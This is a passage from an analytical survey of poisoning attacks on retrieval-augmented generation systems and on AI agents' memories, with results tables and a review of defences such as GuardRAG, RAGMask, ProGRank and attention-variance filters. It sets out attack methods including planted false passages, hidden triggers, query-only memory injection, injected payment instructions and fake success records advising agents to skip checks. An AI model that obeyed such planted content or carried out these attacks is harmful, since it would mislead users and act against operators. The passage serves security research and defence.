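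In the targeted version, the attacker adds one false picture and caption per question. On MultimodalQA, the system gave the attacker's answer up to 46.4% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about its components, and up to 56.8% when the attacker knew the retriever. On a second question set, WebQA, an attacker who knew the retriever got the planted pair retrieved for up to 99.8% of questions, but at most about 23% of answers matched the attacker's. Ha and colleagues suggest that fewer answers matched on WebQA because its system reads two pictures per question, so a genuine picture can appear beside the false one, while the MultimodalQA system reads only one.

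A second version uses a single irrelevant entry to disrupt every question. It exploits the fact that images and questions form separate clusters in the shared embedding space. An image optimised to lie near the question cluster can outrank every legitimate image, whatever the user asks. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the system replied "sorry" or gave similarly useless answers.

That result depends on the attacker having full access to the retriever, the reranker and the generator. It also relies partly on an instruction to the reranker in the entry's caption, so this version combines false evidence with prompt injection. The corpora were small, with 229 entries for MultimodalQA and 2,115 for WebQA, so the planted entry had few legitimate entries to compete with.

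### What attackers aim for

Most of these experiments measure whether the system gives the attacker's chosen answer, partly because that is easy to score. Zou and colleagues' examples include naming the wrong chief executive and falsely reporting that a company faces bankruptcy.

An attacker may instead want the system to refuse. Chang and colleagues, describing earlier work, say that BadRAG can cause denial of service and that Jamming uses planted instructions to change how the generator behaves. Ha and colleagues' "sorry" attack is another example. Refusal is presumably easier to produce than a particular falsehood, since the attacker doesn't have to make anyone believe anything, but users will notice it sooner.

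A slanted opinion is harder to measure because no single answer is wrong. A seller might want a system to recommend a product a little more often, and a campaigner might want one side of a dispute to sound stronger. Tran and colleagues describe an attack called BRRA that plants plausible but biased documents, then adds more documents based on the system's own biased outputs. The slant can then reinforce itself, much as machine-written errors did in the simulations of a shared corpus.

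Some planted entries have a hidden trigger, so the retriever returns them only when a query contains a particular word or phrase. Phantom, another attack in Tran and colleagues' survey, optimises entries to work this way. An operator who tests the system with ordinary questions would find nothing wrong. AgentPoison applies the same idea to agents, whose memories give attackers another place to plant entries. Tran and colleagues distinguish these attacks from ones like TrojanRAG, which builds the trigger into the retriever during training, so cleaning the corpus wouldn't remove it.

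These aims can overlap, since a trigger might produce a chosen answer, a refusal or a slanted answer. Stealing private documents is a separate attack that usually involves sending the system crafted questions and can succeed without changing any entries.

### Differences among retrievers

Zhong and colleagues had already found that some retrievers were much more vulnerable than others. Their attack had no effect on BM25, the keyword formula, and passages made for one retriever rarely worked on another. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on newer retrievers built from large language models. They assumed an attacker with full access to the retriever, planted 50 documents among millions, and counted how often at least one appeared in the top 20 results for an unseen question.

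| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever and BGE-M3 are the older type of encoder, and the rest use language models. The newer ones generally did better, but not consistently. Linq was nearly immune on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries, but very vulnerable on HotpotQA. Among three sizes of Qwen3, the rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the smallest to 11.0% for the largest, though on Natural Questions the middle one did slightly better than the largest.

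Li and colleagues connect Contriever's weakness to its use of the dot product, which gives higher scores to longer embeddings as well as to those closer in direction to the question. In the two-number example, the entry about Apple's chief executive was at (1, 0) and scored 0.60. Stretched to (3, 0), it would score 1.80 and overtake the true answer at 0.96, but its cosine similarity would still be 0.60 because its direction would not change. A very long embedding can also score well for many unrelated questions, which is necessary for this attack.

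Nobody has explained GTE's perfect record. Its developers haven't published the details of its training. Li and colleagues made two changes to a small Qwen3 model, one to the spread of its embeddings and one to its attention, but neither was enough to reproduce GTE's stability.

For every pair of the eight retrievers, documents made for one worked on the other less than 1% of the time. Li and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker could train an imitation of the target retriever and optimise documents against the imitation, but they didn't test this.

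Choosing GTE on the strength of this table would not make the corpus safe. The planted documents were jumbled fragments in several languages, and the study measured only retrieval, not generated answers. A false paragraph that is relevant to the question is a different test, because retrievers are built to return relevant text. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 95% to 97% of the time on Natural Questions with each of three retrievers, including ANCE, which had resisted Zhong and colleagues' gibberish fairly well. A retriever that is better at matching text to questions may also be better at finding the false paragraph, just as Cuconasu and colleagues' stronger retrievers found stronger distractors.

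### How realistic are the tests?

The tests favor the attacker by assuming that they know the question. Although people phrase questions unpredictably, the exact wording doesn't matter much. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting the texts, the black-box attack still succeeded 87% of the time on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS MARCO. The attacker does need to foresee the topic, which is easy for a topic such as a company's finances and much harder for an obscure request that one person makes once.

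A bigger concession is that the researchers put the planted texts straight into the corpus. A real attacker has to get past defenses such as Wikipedia editors, a crawler that skips unknown sites or a company's access controls, and the entry has to stay in the corpus until someone asks the question. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, from research on poisoning training data, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The estimate makes the threat plausible for open sources but doesn't help in judging a closed corpus, where an insider would be the more likely attacker.

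CorruptRAG's attacker must also know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues reply that the attacker could ask the system before the attack. That is fair, but it contradicts their assumption that the attacker can't query it. An attacker who can query the system could also test a planted entry and revise it. The experiments may therefore understate what a real attacker could do, as they also do by leaving out adaptive attacks designed around a known defence.

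The reported success rates may also not hold for current systems, because none of the experiments that scored answers used a model released in 2026. Zou and colleagues mainly used PaLM 2 to generate answers, and later work on text attacks mainly used models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

There is much less evidence from live systems. Zou and colleagues' "real-world applications" are a chatbot and an agent that they set up themselves, the chatbot with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Tran and colleagues describe a case involving a commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365, in which researchers showed that a retrieval workflow could expose content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted. This was a leak rather than a planted answer, but it suggests that deleting a document may not be enough to keep a system from accessing its contents, which would matter to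 anyone trying to clean up a poisoned corpus.

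## Poisoned memory: entries the system writes itself

An agent that keeps a memory adds entries to its own corpus, so an attacker can poison the corpus without access to it. A false statement in an e-mail or on a web page may be enough if the agent reads and stores it. Agents can store honest mistakes in the same way.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, give the example of an e-mail assistant. An attacker sends a message claiming that one of the user's colleagues has a new address, and the assistant makes a note of it. When the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the assistant retrieves the note and sends the e-mail to the attacker.

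The user might not have trusted the e-mail's sender, but the note may contain only the new address. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* how the origin gets lost. The model receives the user's request, outside documents and tool results as one stretch of text, and can't reliably distinguish their sources. It then stores what seems useful, typically without any check on the new entry. When the retriever later returns the entry, the agent treats it as existing knowledge.

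Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two formulas:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here Mₜ is the memory after session t, τₜ is the record of everything that happened in that session, xₜ is the user's opening request, and cₜ is what the retriever returns for that request. The write operation U may copy the record, summarise it or extract facts from it. An attacker who controls one document in one session controls part of τₜ, and can affect any later session through the memory. Without a memory, the attacker's text would have to be in the model's context in every session the attacker wanted to affect.

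### Why one success rate is not enough

An attack on memory has to succeed at two stages, which may be weeks apart. At the write stage, the false content has to survive in a stored entry. At the retrieval stage, a later request has to bring that entry back, and the agent has to act on it. For any one later task,

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If these probabilities are 98%, 50% and 20%, the attack changes the agent's behaviour in 9.8% of later tasks. The write rate alone would make it look ten times as dangerous. An operator can also use the separate rates to find where a memory is weak. For example, one system may store almost anything but seldom retrieve it, while another stores little but puts all of it into every prompt.

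Results can't be meaningfully compared by label alone, because studies use the same labels for different measurements. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for successful writes, whereas most other studies use it for changes in behaviour. Dash and colleagues define "retrieval success rate" as the share of successful writes that later influence the agent, but Yang and colleagues define it as the share of later sessions in which the poison reaches the prompt.

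### From direct access to ordinary questions

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of the main studies, skipped the write stage by assuming that the attacker could add entries to the memory directly. It also assumed that the attacker could inspect the encoder and get a trigger phrase into the user's request. The trigger moves the request's embedding away from those of ordinary requests and close to those of other requests with the same trigger. The planted entries also contain the trigger, so they become the request's nearest neighbours.

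AgentPoison tested attacks on agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records. Planted entries made up less than 0.1% of the memory. The retriever returned them 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which fits the retrieval figure better. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1%.

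*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that requires no direct access to the agent's memory, only questions that any user could submit. It relies on the agent storing its own reasoning with each question. The attacker asks about one patient and falsely claims that the patient's data are now under another patient's number. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and stores it. The attacker phases out the claim over a series of questions, until the stored question looks ordinary and only the stored reasoning contains the false link. When a clinician later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the stored question and reasoning as an example and looks up the wrong patient.

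The researchers counted a write as successful if the agent produced the false reasoning in response to an attack question. The three agents did so 98.2% of the time on average. The attack then changed the reasoning on 76.8% of later questions about the victim, ranging from 57.0% for swapped patients to 98.9% for a shopping agent using GPT-4o. The health-record and question-answering agents kept a record of every task because their users couldn't easily judge the results, so they stored any false reasoning they produced.

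MINJA needs all users to share one memory. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memories are common, since agents need many examples to learn from. They suggest that an attacker could hijack a user's account if each user has a separate memory, but an attacker who can do that has little need for a subtle attack.

Torres and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that an attacker has direct access or access to the agent. The attacker in their study only sends e-mail to someone whose assistant reads it, and does not control what the user later asks. Across five agents and four language models, the false content entered the memory about 98% of the time and was activated about 60% of the time. The 98% rate is plausible for assistants that keep something from every message, which Torres and colleagues describe as the usual design.

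### False records of success

An agent that learns from experience looks for past tasks that went well. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) exploits this by planting records of successes that never happened. One record, with tags that describe its method as validated and safe, recommends skipping the checks on a data file and marking them as passed. A request needs no trigger to retrieve the record, because the record resembles ordinary work.

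In one test, a data-analysis agent had 110 stored records, 10 of them poisoned. Its retriever combined the top three results from a keyword search with the top three from an embedding search. For 12 ordinary requests, it returned 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned. If it had picked records at random, about 9% would have been poisoned. Combining the lists helped the attacker because a poisoned record needed a high rank in only one of them.

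This experiment shows that a few well-placed precedents can dominate what an agent reads, but it is weak evidence about what the agent does with them. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopted unsafe shortcuts, yet the only rate they report is the share of retrieved records that were poisoned. They also wrote the requests and all 110 records themselves, and loaded the poisoned and benign records from the same file. Poisoned records might have been retrieved less often from a memory built up by real users.

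The agent built the poisoned memory by running code it found in a document. An attacker who can get an agent to run code could probably do worse than plant bad advice, so an operator would have to fix that weakness regardless of the memory.

### How the agent decides what to keep

Dash and colleagues identify four ways in which text enters memory. A message may tell the agent to remember something. The operator's standing prompt may tell it to keep whatever seems relevant. The agent may store a summary of a long session to save space, or it may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only an explicit request to remember looks like a command. In the other cases the model decides what to keep, so it can store a plausible false statement.

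To measure the results, the researchers built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. After each attack, a language model checked the memory for the planted content. A new session then made a related request, and they checked whether the planted content influenced the response. The influence rates in the table count only attacks that passed the write stage.

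| What the attacker planted | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: influence if written | Hermes: written | Hermes: influence if written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| A command that waits for a common reply from the user | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| A claim repeated until summaries include it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
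| A false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| A false record of past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| A false step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

The overall attack success rate is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from how they use memory. Hermes saves more readily and summarises sooner. It also loads its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when it runs a search. These features make Hermes good at long tasks, but they also make it easier to poison.

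False records of success got into OpenClaw's memory almost four times as often as false facts, but the gap was small in Hermes. Precedents may therefore be easier to plant than plain assertions, at least in an agent that is selective about what it stores.

The researchers simplified the e-mail, chat and web page attacks by putting the attacker's text straight into the prompt, labelled as outside data, and telling the agent not to trust it. An agent in real use might get no such warning, so the write rates for those routes could be too low. The benchmark also tested only one model, so its results don't show how much a stronger one would resist.

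### What different memory designs preserve

MemoryDojo varies the memory system and runs the agent for many sessions after the attack. In its main test, Yang and colleagues used 93 sequences of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. They added one malicious instruction, such as to send a payment, to a tool's result in the first session and did not tamper with later sessions. The agent and its memory both used the model GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers had another model repeatedly rewrite the instruction to suit each memory system, using results from a separate set of practice tasks.

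| Memory system | Instruction written | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Acted on after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti (a graph of facts) | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta (a fixed core plus searchable archives) | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
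| Memora (facts linked to past sessions) | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Before rewriting, Graphiti and A-MEM stored the instruction equally often, and the agent followed it in about 23% of cases once either system had retrieved it. Graphiti did better only because it retrieved the instruction less often. It can keep the full text of a session, but its search returns short facts drawn from that text, which often omit the instruction. Mem0 lost more of the instructions at the write stage, when it turned each session into facts.

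*MemPoison* (2026), which covers ten agents, found a similar pattern. Memories that kept text in intact pieces were the most vulnerable, summarised notes were less so, and stores of separate facts were relatively resistant. Content from tools and other agents did more damage than content typed by the user. Breaking text into facts seems to weaken an attack that depends on exact wording. But it isn't a reliable filter, because a short false fact may pass through intact, and in Dash and colleagues' test, repetition helped false claims get into the summaries.

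The ranking also depends on the language model. When Yang and colleagues ran the rewritten attacks with GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the instruction in every later task, yet the agent followed it in only 15.1% of them. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Letta retrieved it less often, in 72.2% of tasks, but the agent followed it in 46.3%. An operator therefore can't use this table to choose a safe memory system without testing that system with the intended model.

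The instructions lasted well beyond the session that introduced them. In sequences of up to 60 tasks from different areas, the attack's effect faded in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, the attack continued to affect about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta includes its core memory in every prompt.

An agent that retrieves and follows a malicious instruction can also create a new poisoned entry when it records the session, much as flawed work led to more flawed work in Xiong and colleagues' agents. In A-MEM, 39.7% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one of these later entries, and rewriting the instruction raised the share to 62.8%. Deleting the original entry would have left the later ones in memory.

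### When the memory already holds honest entries

The high early figures may be largely due to nearly empty memories. If a retriever returns three entries and the memory holds only two, both poisoned, it will return both whatever the user asks. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested this by repeating MINJA on a health-record agent, first with an empty memory and then with one that already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

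The attack success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 52.94% to zero with the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. Asking four poisoned questions instead of two made little difference.

The retriever helps explain such a large drop. It ranked entries by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. Swapping one nine-character patient number for another takes at most nine edits, while adding a 60-character sentence takes about 60. A legitimate question about the same patient can therefore easily outrank a poisoned question with a false claim attached.

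The protection weakened when the agent retrieved more entries. With four poisoned questions in the memory, GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate rose from 6% with three retrieved entries to 20% with five and 38% with ten. Llama's rose from zero to 13.33% and then 27.27%. In Zou and colleagues' test on HotpotQA, by contrast, retrieving 50 texts made their attack less successful. The two results are compatible because retrieving more entries dilutes poisoned entries that already fill the top places, but also brings in poisoned entries that had ranked just below the cutoff.

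Sunil and colleagues infer that a real system with millions of records would be very hard to attack this way. Their experiment was too narrow to support so strong a conclusion. It tried 50 wordings of the false claim, but with only one pair of patients and one later question, and it never tested a large memory. The attacks on RAG also showed that size alone gives a corpus little protection.

Dong and colleagues had themselves varied the number of honest entries, with mixed results. As the number of ordinary questions rose from 25 to 100, MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, a set of health records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, another such set, and from 98.9% to 97.8% on shopping. They suggest that MIMIC-III differs because its questions are short and look alike whichever patient they concern, so honest entries about other patients compete with the poisoned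 ones.

None of those ordinary questions mentioned the victim, but two of Sunil and colleagues' six entries did. That may be why the six entries gave more protection than a hundred did in the other study, although the studies also used different retrievers. A patient nobody has asked about before would get the least protection.

MemoryDojo has a larger test with newer models. Before the attack, Yang and colleagues filled each memory with an average of 48 conversations between a user and an assistant. On the same mixed tasks, the share of later tasks that retrieved the malicious instruction fell from 70.0% without these conversations to 38.0% with them in A-MEM, and from 55.7% to 7.9% in Letta. In Letta, the agent no longer acted on the instruction at all.

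The attack still worked in the other four systems, but less often. With Memora, the agent followed the instruction in 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2% of the sequences. A single success may be enough to cause harm if the instruction is to make a payment or leak a document. The objection that the early figures were too high is therefore correct, but an established memory doesn't make an agent safe.

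### Outside the laboratory

Dash and colleagues cite "real-world incidents" involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. The phrase covers two kinds of events. In the Gemini and Bedrock cases, security researchers demonstrated that they could plant lasting memories in a commercial product. Cisco's MemoryTrap was another such demonstration. These demonstrations prove that a weakness exists outside test agents, but not that anyone has used it against the public.

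Microsoft reported a case that comes closer to a real attack. In February 2026, its security researchers described what they call AI recommendation poisoning, which means manipulating assistants' memories for profit. The aim is to make assistants give the kind of slanted recommendations discussed in the previous section.

Yang and colleagues also cite TrapDoor, a real malware campaign that the security company Socket reported in May 2026. It reached 34 software packages, but Yang and colleagues don't explain what part agents' memories played in it. Neither they nor Dash and colleagues give a success rate for any attack outside a test, so how often poisoned memories have harmed real users remains unknown.

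## Detecting poisoned entries

Detection means deciding whether an entry, or a whole set of retrieved entries, is likely to contain poison. A detector computes a number called a signal and compares it with a threshold:

flag x if s(x) > t

Here x is the entry or set, s(x) is its signal and t is the threshold. A lower threshold catches more poisoned text but also flags more clean text, and even a small false-positive rate adds up across a retrieved set. If a detector wrongly removes 5% of clean entries and its mistakes are independent, it will remove at least one entry from a clean set of ten about 40% of the time.

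Detection can only work if poison differs measurably from clean text. Choudhary and colleagues, whose attention measure appeared earlier, argue that successful poison must differ in this way. Suppose an attacker controls one of ten retrieved passages and the other nine support the true answer. If the generator still gives the false answer, the attacker's passage must have had far more influence than any of the others, and that influence should be measurable. Similar reasoning applies to retrieval, because when an irrelevant text ranks highly, something in it must account for the high score.

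### Improbable wording

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens) )

If a language model gives every token a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. Ordinary prose has low perplexity and gibberish has high perplexity, so a perplexity filter should easily catch passages like those of Zhong and colleagues, which an optimiser assembled word by word to match many questions.

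*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) reports perplexity measured with GPT-2, a small, older language model. Clean documents had a perplexity of 143. Documents containing words an optimiser chose to raise their retrieval score had a perplexity of 989 when the target retriever was Contriever and 5,726 when it was ANCE, but only 113 when it was Multilingual E5.

Fluent poisoned documents always had lower perplexity than clean text. On Natural Questions, documents with the question copied into them had a perplexity of 119, and those that a specially trained language model had rewritten to rank highly had a perplexity of 74. A filter that removes documents above a perplexity threshold could not remove these without also removing a large share of the clean ones.

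Some legitimate entries have high perplexity, such as lists of part numbers, chemical formulas and badly scanned letters. A filter that removes them does the most harm when no other entry contains the same information.

### Entries that resemble one another

An attacker who plants several entries for one question usually makes them support the same false answer, so the entries tend to be alike. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checked this for three attacks on three question sets. In 896 of 900 cases, the poisoned documents were closer to one another than to the honest ones.

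GuardRAG removes groups of similar documents before they reach the generator. It uses only embeddings, whereas Jiao and colleagues class TrustRAG, an earlier defence, among methods that generally need extra computation to resolve unreliable or conflicting evidence.

GuardRAG first retrieves ten documents instead of five, to bring in more unpoisoned evidence. When two documents are near copies, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, it keeps only the higher-ranked one.

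GuardRAG then finds the distance from each remaining document to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and looks for the largest gap between consecutive values. The midpoint of that gap becomes the threshold for grouping documents. Suppose the distances for five planted documents go up to 0.32, while those for the five honest ones start at 0.60. If the gap between 0.32 and 0.60 is the largest, the threshold is 0.46, so the planted documents can merge into a group while the honest ones stay separate. GuardRAG forms no groups if the threshold is above 0.702, which is 80% of the average distance between honest documents in a separate sample.

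Finally, it scores every group of at least three documents:

S = r · log(n + 1) · 1/(σ + ε)

Here r is the cosine similarity between the question and the centre of the group, n is the number of documents in the group, σ is their average distance from the centre, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Groups score higher when they are relevant, large and tightly packed, and GuardRAG deletes the group with the highest score. If no group has at least three members, it deletes nothing.

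In one test, GPT-4o answered questions from ten candidate documents after an attacker had planted five PoisonedRAG texts for each question.

| Question set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, GuardRAG | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 30% | 8% | 73% | 84% |
| Natural Questions | 40% | 0% | 63% | 86% |
| MS MARCO | 23% | 2% | 70% | 88% |

GuardRAG removed all of the retrieved poison on HotpotQA and Natural Questions and 95% of it on MS MARCO. It also removed 3%, 6% and 10% of the unpoisoned documents, respectively. Since no poison got through on HotpotQA, it can't explain the 8% attack success rate there. GPT-4o may have made those errors without any poison, or it may have mentioned the false answer while giving another, since the scoring counted any output that contained the attacker's phrase. The 0% rate is compatible with a true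 rate of up to about 3%, because the 900 cases imply about 100 questions for each combination of dataset and attack.

In a test with Llama-2-13B and three planted texts, retrieving ten documents instead of five without grouping them barely changed attack success, from 76% to 74%. Grouping and deletion with five documents cut attack success to 8%, but accuracy was only 60% because too little unpoisoned evidence remained. With ten documents and grouping, attack success was 3% and accuracy was 86%.

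Jiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who generated 15 candidate texts and used GuardRAG's feedback to choose five that were less alike. GuardRAG still reduced this attack's success, but only from 77% to 23%. A single planted entry, like CorruptRAG's, can't form a group of three by itself, so GuardRAG will usually leave it in place.

Unpoisoned entries form tight groups too, for example when several newspapers rewrite the same press release. Jiao and colleagues tested this by adding paraphrases of correct passages to clean results. GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the unpoisoned documents, and accuracy fell from 90% on the original results to 72%. Near-identical copies did not lower accuracy, because GuardRAG had already reduced each set of copies to one document.

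An entry's similarity to the question is a weaker sign of poisoning than its similarity to other entries, because retrievers choose entries that are similar to the question. For example, a company's help page that prints each customer's question above the answer would look as suspicious as a planted entry that copies the question.

### Masking, splitting and probing

When an attacker adds a few words to make an irrelevant document rank highly, the document's score depends on those words. RAGMask, one of Pathmanathan and colleagues' two methods, tests for this dependence. It retrieves more documents than it needs, hides one short stretch of each document at a time, and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, RAGMask discards those words. It then ranks the documents again using the remaining text.

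Their other method, RAGPart, splits each document into N fragments, embeds each one separately, and averages the embeddings within every combination of k fragments. With five fragments taken three at a time, a document has ten averaged embeddings. RAGPart then runs ten searches, one for each combination, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

Suppose two of the five fragments contain the attacker's words. Of the ten possible combinations of three fragments, nine include at least one poisoned fragment and three include both. If one poisoned fragment were enough to make a combination rank highly, the document would rank highly in nine of the ten searches. If averaging dilutes the poison so that it takes two, the document would rank highly in only three, and a clean document could outrank it. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume it takes two, so their calculation explains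 how the method could work but doesn't prove that it does.

In tests on two question sets with four retrievers, RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced the retrieval of poisoned documents for every type of attack. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, and RAGMask lost fewer useful documents. But the attacks altered randomly chosen, irrelevant documents to make them rank highly, which is the situation the defences were designed for. A false paragraph on the right topic would match the question throughout, so RAGMask would have no particular words to mask.

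RAGMask can also penalise a long annual report in which one sentence names the chief executive. Hiding that sentence would sharply lower the report's similarity to a question about who runs the company, even though it is the sentence the user needs.

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for instability inside the retriever. In the version they used to test full answers, they randomly switch off some of the passage's words and some of the encoder's internal units, 20 times for each passage. Each time, they calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the match score would respond to small changes in a few of the retriever's parameters. They measure how well the gradients agree with

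Rep = ‖average gradient‖ / √(average of ‖gradient‖²)

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If all the gradients are the same, Rep is 1. If half are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5) and Rep is about 0.71. ProGRank subtracts −log(Rep) from the passage's score, along with a second penalty for gradients that stray far from the average. Both penalties count most for passages with high scores, because only those can reach the top-k.

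Averaged over three attacks, ProGRank cut attack success from 88.2% to 1.1% on HotpotQA, from 67.8% to 0% on Natural Questions, and from 79.9% to 3.3% on MS MARCO. When the attacker adapted to ProGRank, attack success averaged between 1.6% and 4.9%. Under the original attacks, the system answered correctly only 38% to 45% of the time, so avoiding the attacker's answer often meant giving no answer or a different wrong one. Without an attack, ProGRank lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA.

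The attacks in this test all used words an optimiser had chosen, which is the kind of poison most likely to be unstable. Yin and colleagues say they don't assume all poison is unstable. An unpoisoned passage may also be unstable if it matches a question about a rare disease only because it contains the disease's name.

### Changes in the answer

The detectors so far can run before the generator reads anything. Removing an entry and generating the answer again measures its influence more directly, as in the earlier calculation with Tim Cook. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, turn this into a detector called the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch, or ZKIP. Each entry gets the score

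Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ · max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without entry i, ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when entry i is removed, and λ is 0.5. ZKIP removes the entry with the highest score and generates a final answer from the rest.

Suppose removing one entry changes the answer from "Tim Cook" to "Sam Altman", the two answers have a similarity of 0.4, and the model's uncertainty falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The entry scores (1 − 0.4) + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.9. An entry whose removal changes neither the answer nor the uncertainty scores 0.

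ZKIP reduced the measured attack success rate to zero in every completed test on Natural Questions. The reduction was small for embedding-based retrievers, where attacks had succeeded only 2.9% to 10.1% of the time without a defence. Each test included between 33 and 190 questions that could be attacked, so even the highest rate would mean at most about 19 successes. Each question also had at most one poisoned entry among the five retrieved, and the attacks were simple rewrites by a language model. Yin and colleagues later re-tested ZKIP with stronger attacks and found much weaker protection.

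Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that ZKIP can miss poisoned entries that support each other. They propose removing entries one at a time and retesting the rest after each removal, but they haven't measured how well this works. If no poisoned entry stands out in the first round, the method may start by removing a clean one.

An honest entry can score highly when it contains a fact that no other entry has. If only one of five passages gives the population of Newport, Wales, removing it will change the answer, so ZKIP may delete the only useful source. Kumar and colleagues attribute a loss of correct passages to this kind of mistake. When 30% of their data was poisoned, the share of questions with the correct passage in the top five fell from 31.8% to 27.4% after filtering. ZKIP also needs six generator runs for five entries, plus a final run if removing an entry requires a new answer.

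### The attention-variance filter

Choudhary and colleagues use attention as a cheaper substitute for removal. Their filter gives each passage the normalised score

aᵢ = 100 · Aᵢ / Σ Aⱼ, summed over all retrieved passages j

where Aᵢ is the attention that the answer's tokens give to the most-attended tokens in passage i. The scores add up to 100, so ten passages with equal attention would score 10 each. The filter then works as follows:

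1. Arrange the passages in order of their attention scores. Models pay slightly more attention to text near the end of the prompt, and this ordering reduces the bias.
2. Run the generator and calculate each passage's normalised score.
3. Calculate the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. If it is at or below the threshold, stop and keep the remaining passages.
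4. If the variance is above the threshold, remove the passage with the highest score.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the variance is low enough or the filter has removed as many passages as its budget allows.

The variance threshold in the main tests was 26.2. Suppose one of ten passages scores 30 and the other nine score about 7.8 each. The variance is (20² + 9 × 2.2²) / 10, or about 44, so the filter removes the passage that scored 30. If the top passage scored 20 instead, the variance would be about 11 and the filter would keep everything. When the other nine passages have equal scores, the filter removes a passage only if it receives more than about a quarter of the attention.

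Choudhary and colleagues measured the variance of clean sets with one model, Llama 2, and set the threshold one standard deviation above the mean. This flags a fair number of clean sets. They accept these false positives because losing one clean passage rarely matters when most of the others are clean too. In the main tests, the filter could remove at most a tenth of the ten retrieved passages, or one passage.

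Before testing the filter, they measured how stealthy existing attacks were. A defender saw two retrieved sets for the same question, one clean and one with poison, and had to say which was which. The defender's advantage is

advantage = | P(correct guess) − 1/2 |

and an attack is perfectly stealthy if no efficient method gives the defender an advantage above zero. Choosing the set with the higher attention variance was right 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28. This figure covers only attacks that had fooled an undefended system.

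The table gives results for the full filter on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events. The attacker planted one PoisonedRAG text among the ten passages, and the filter counted attention to all the words in each passage.

| Generator | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter | Accuracy without an attack, no filter | Accuracy without an attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
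| Mistral-7B | 23.4% | 8.6% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| Llama 2 | 17.2% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 29.4% | 6.2% | 71.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 17.0% | 8.6% | 56.0% | 57.0% |
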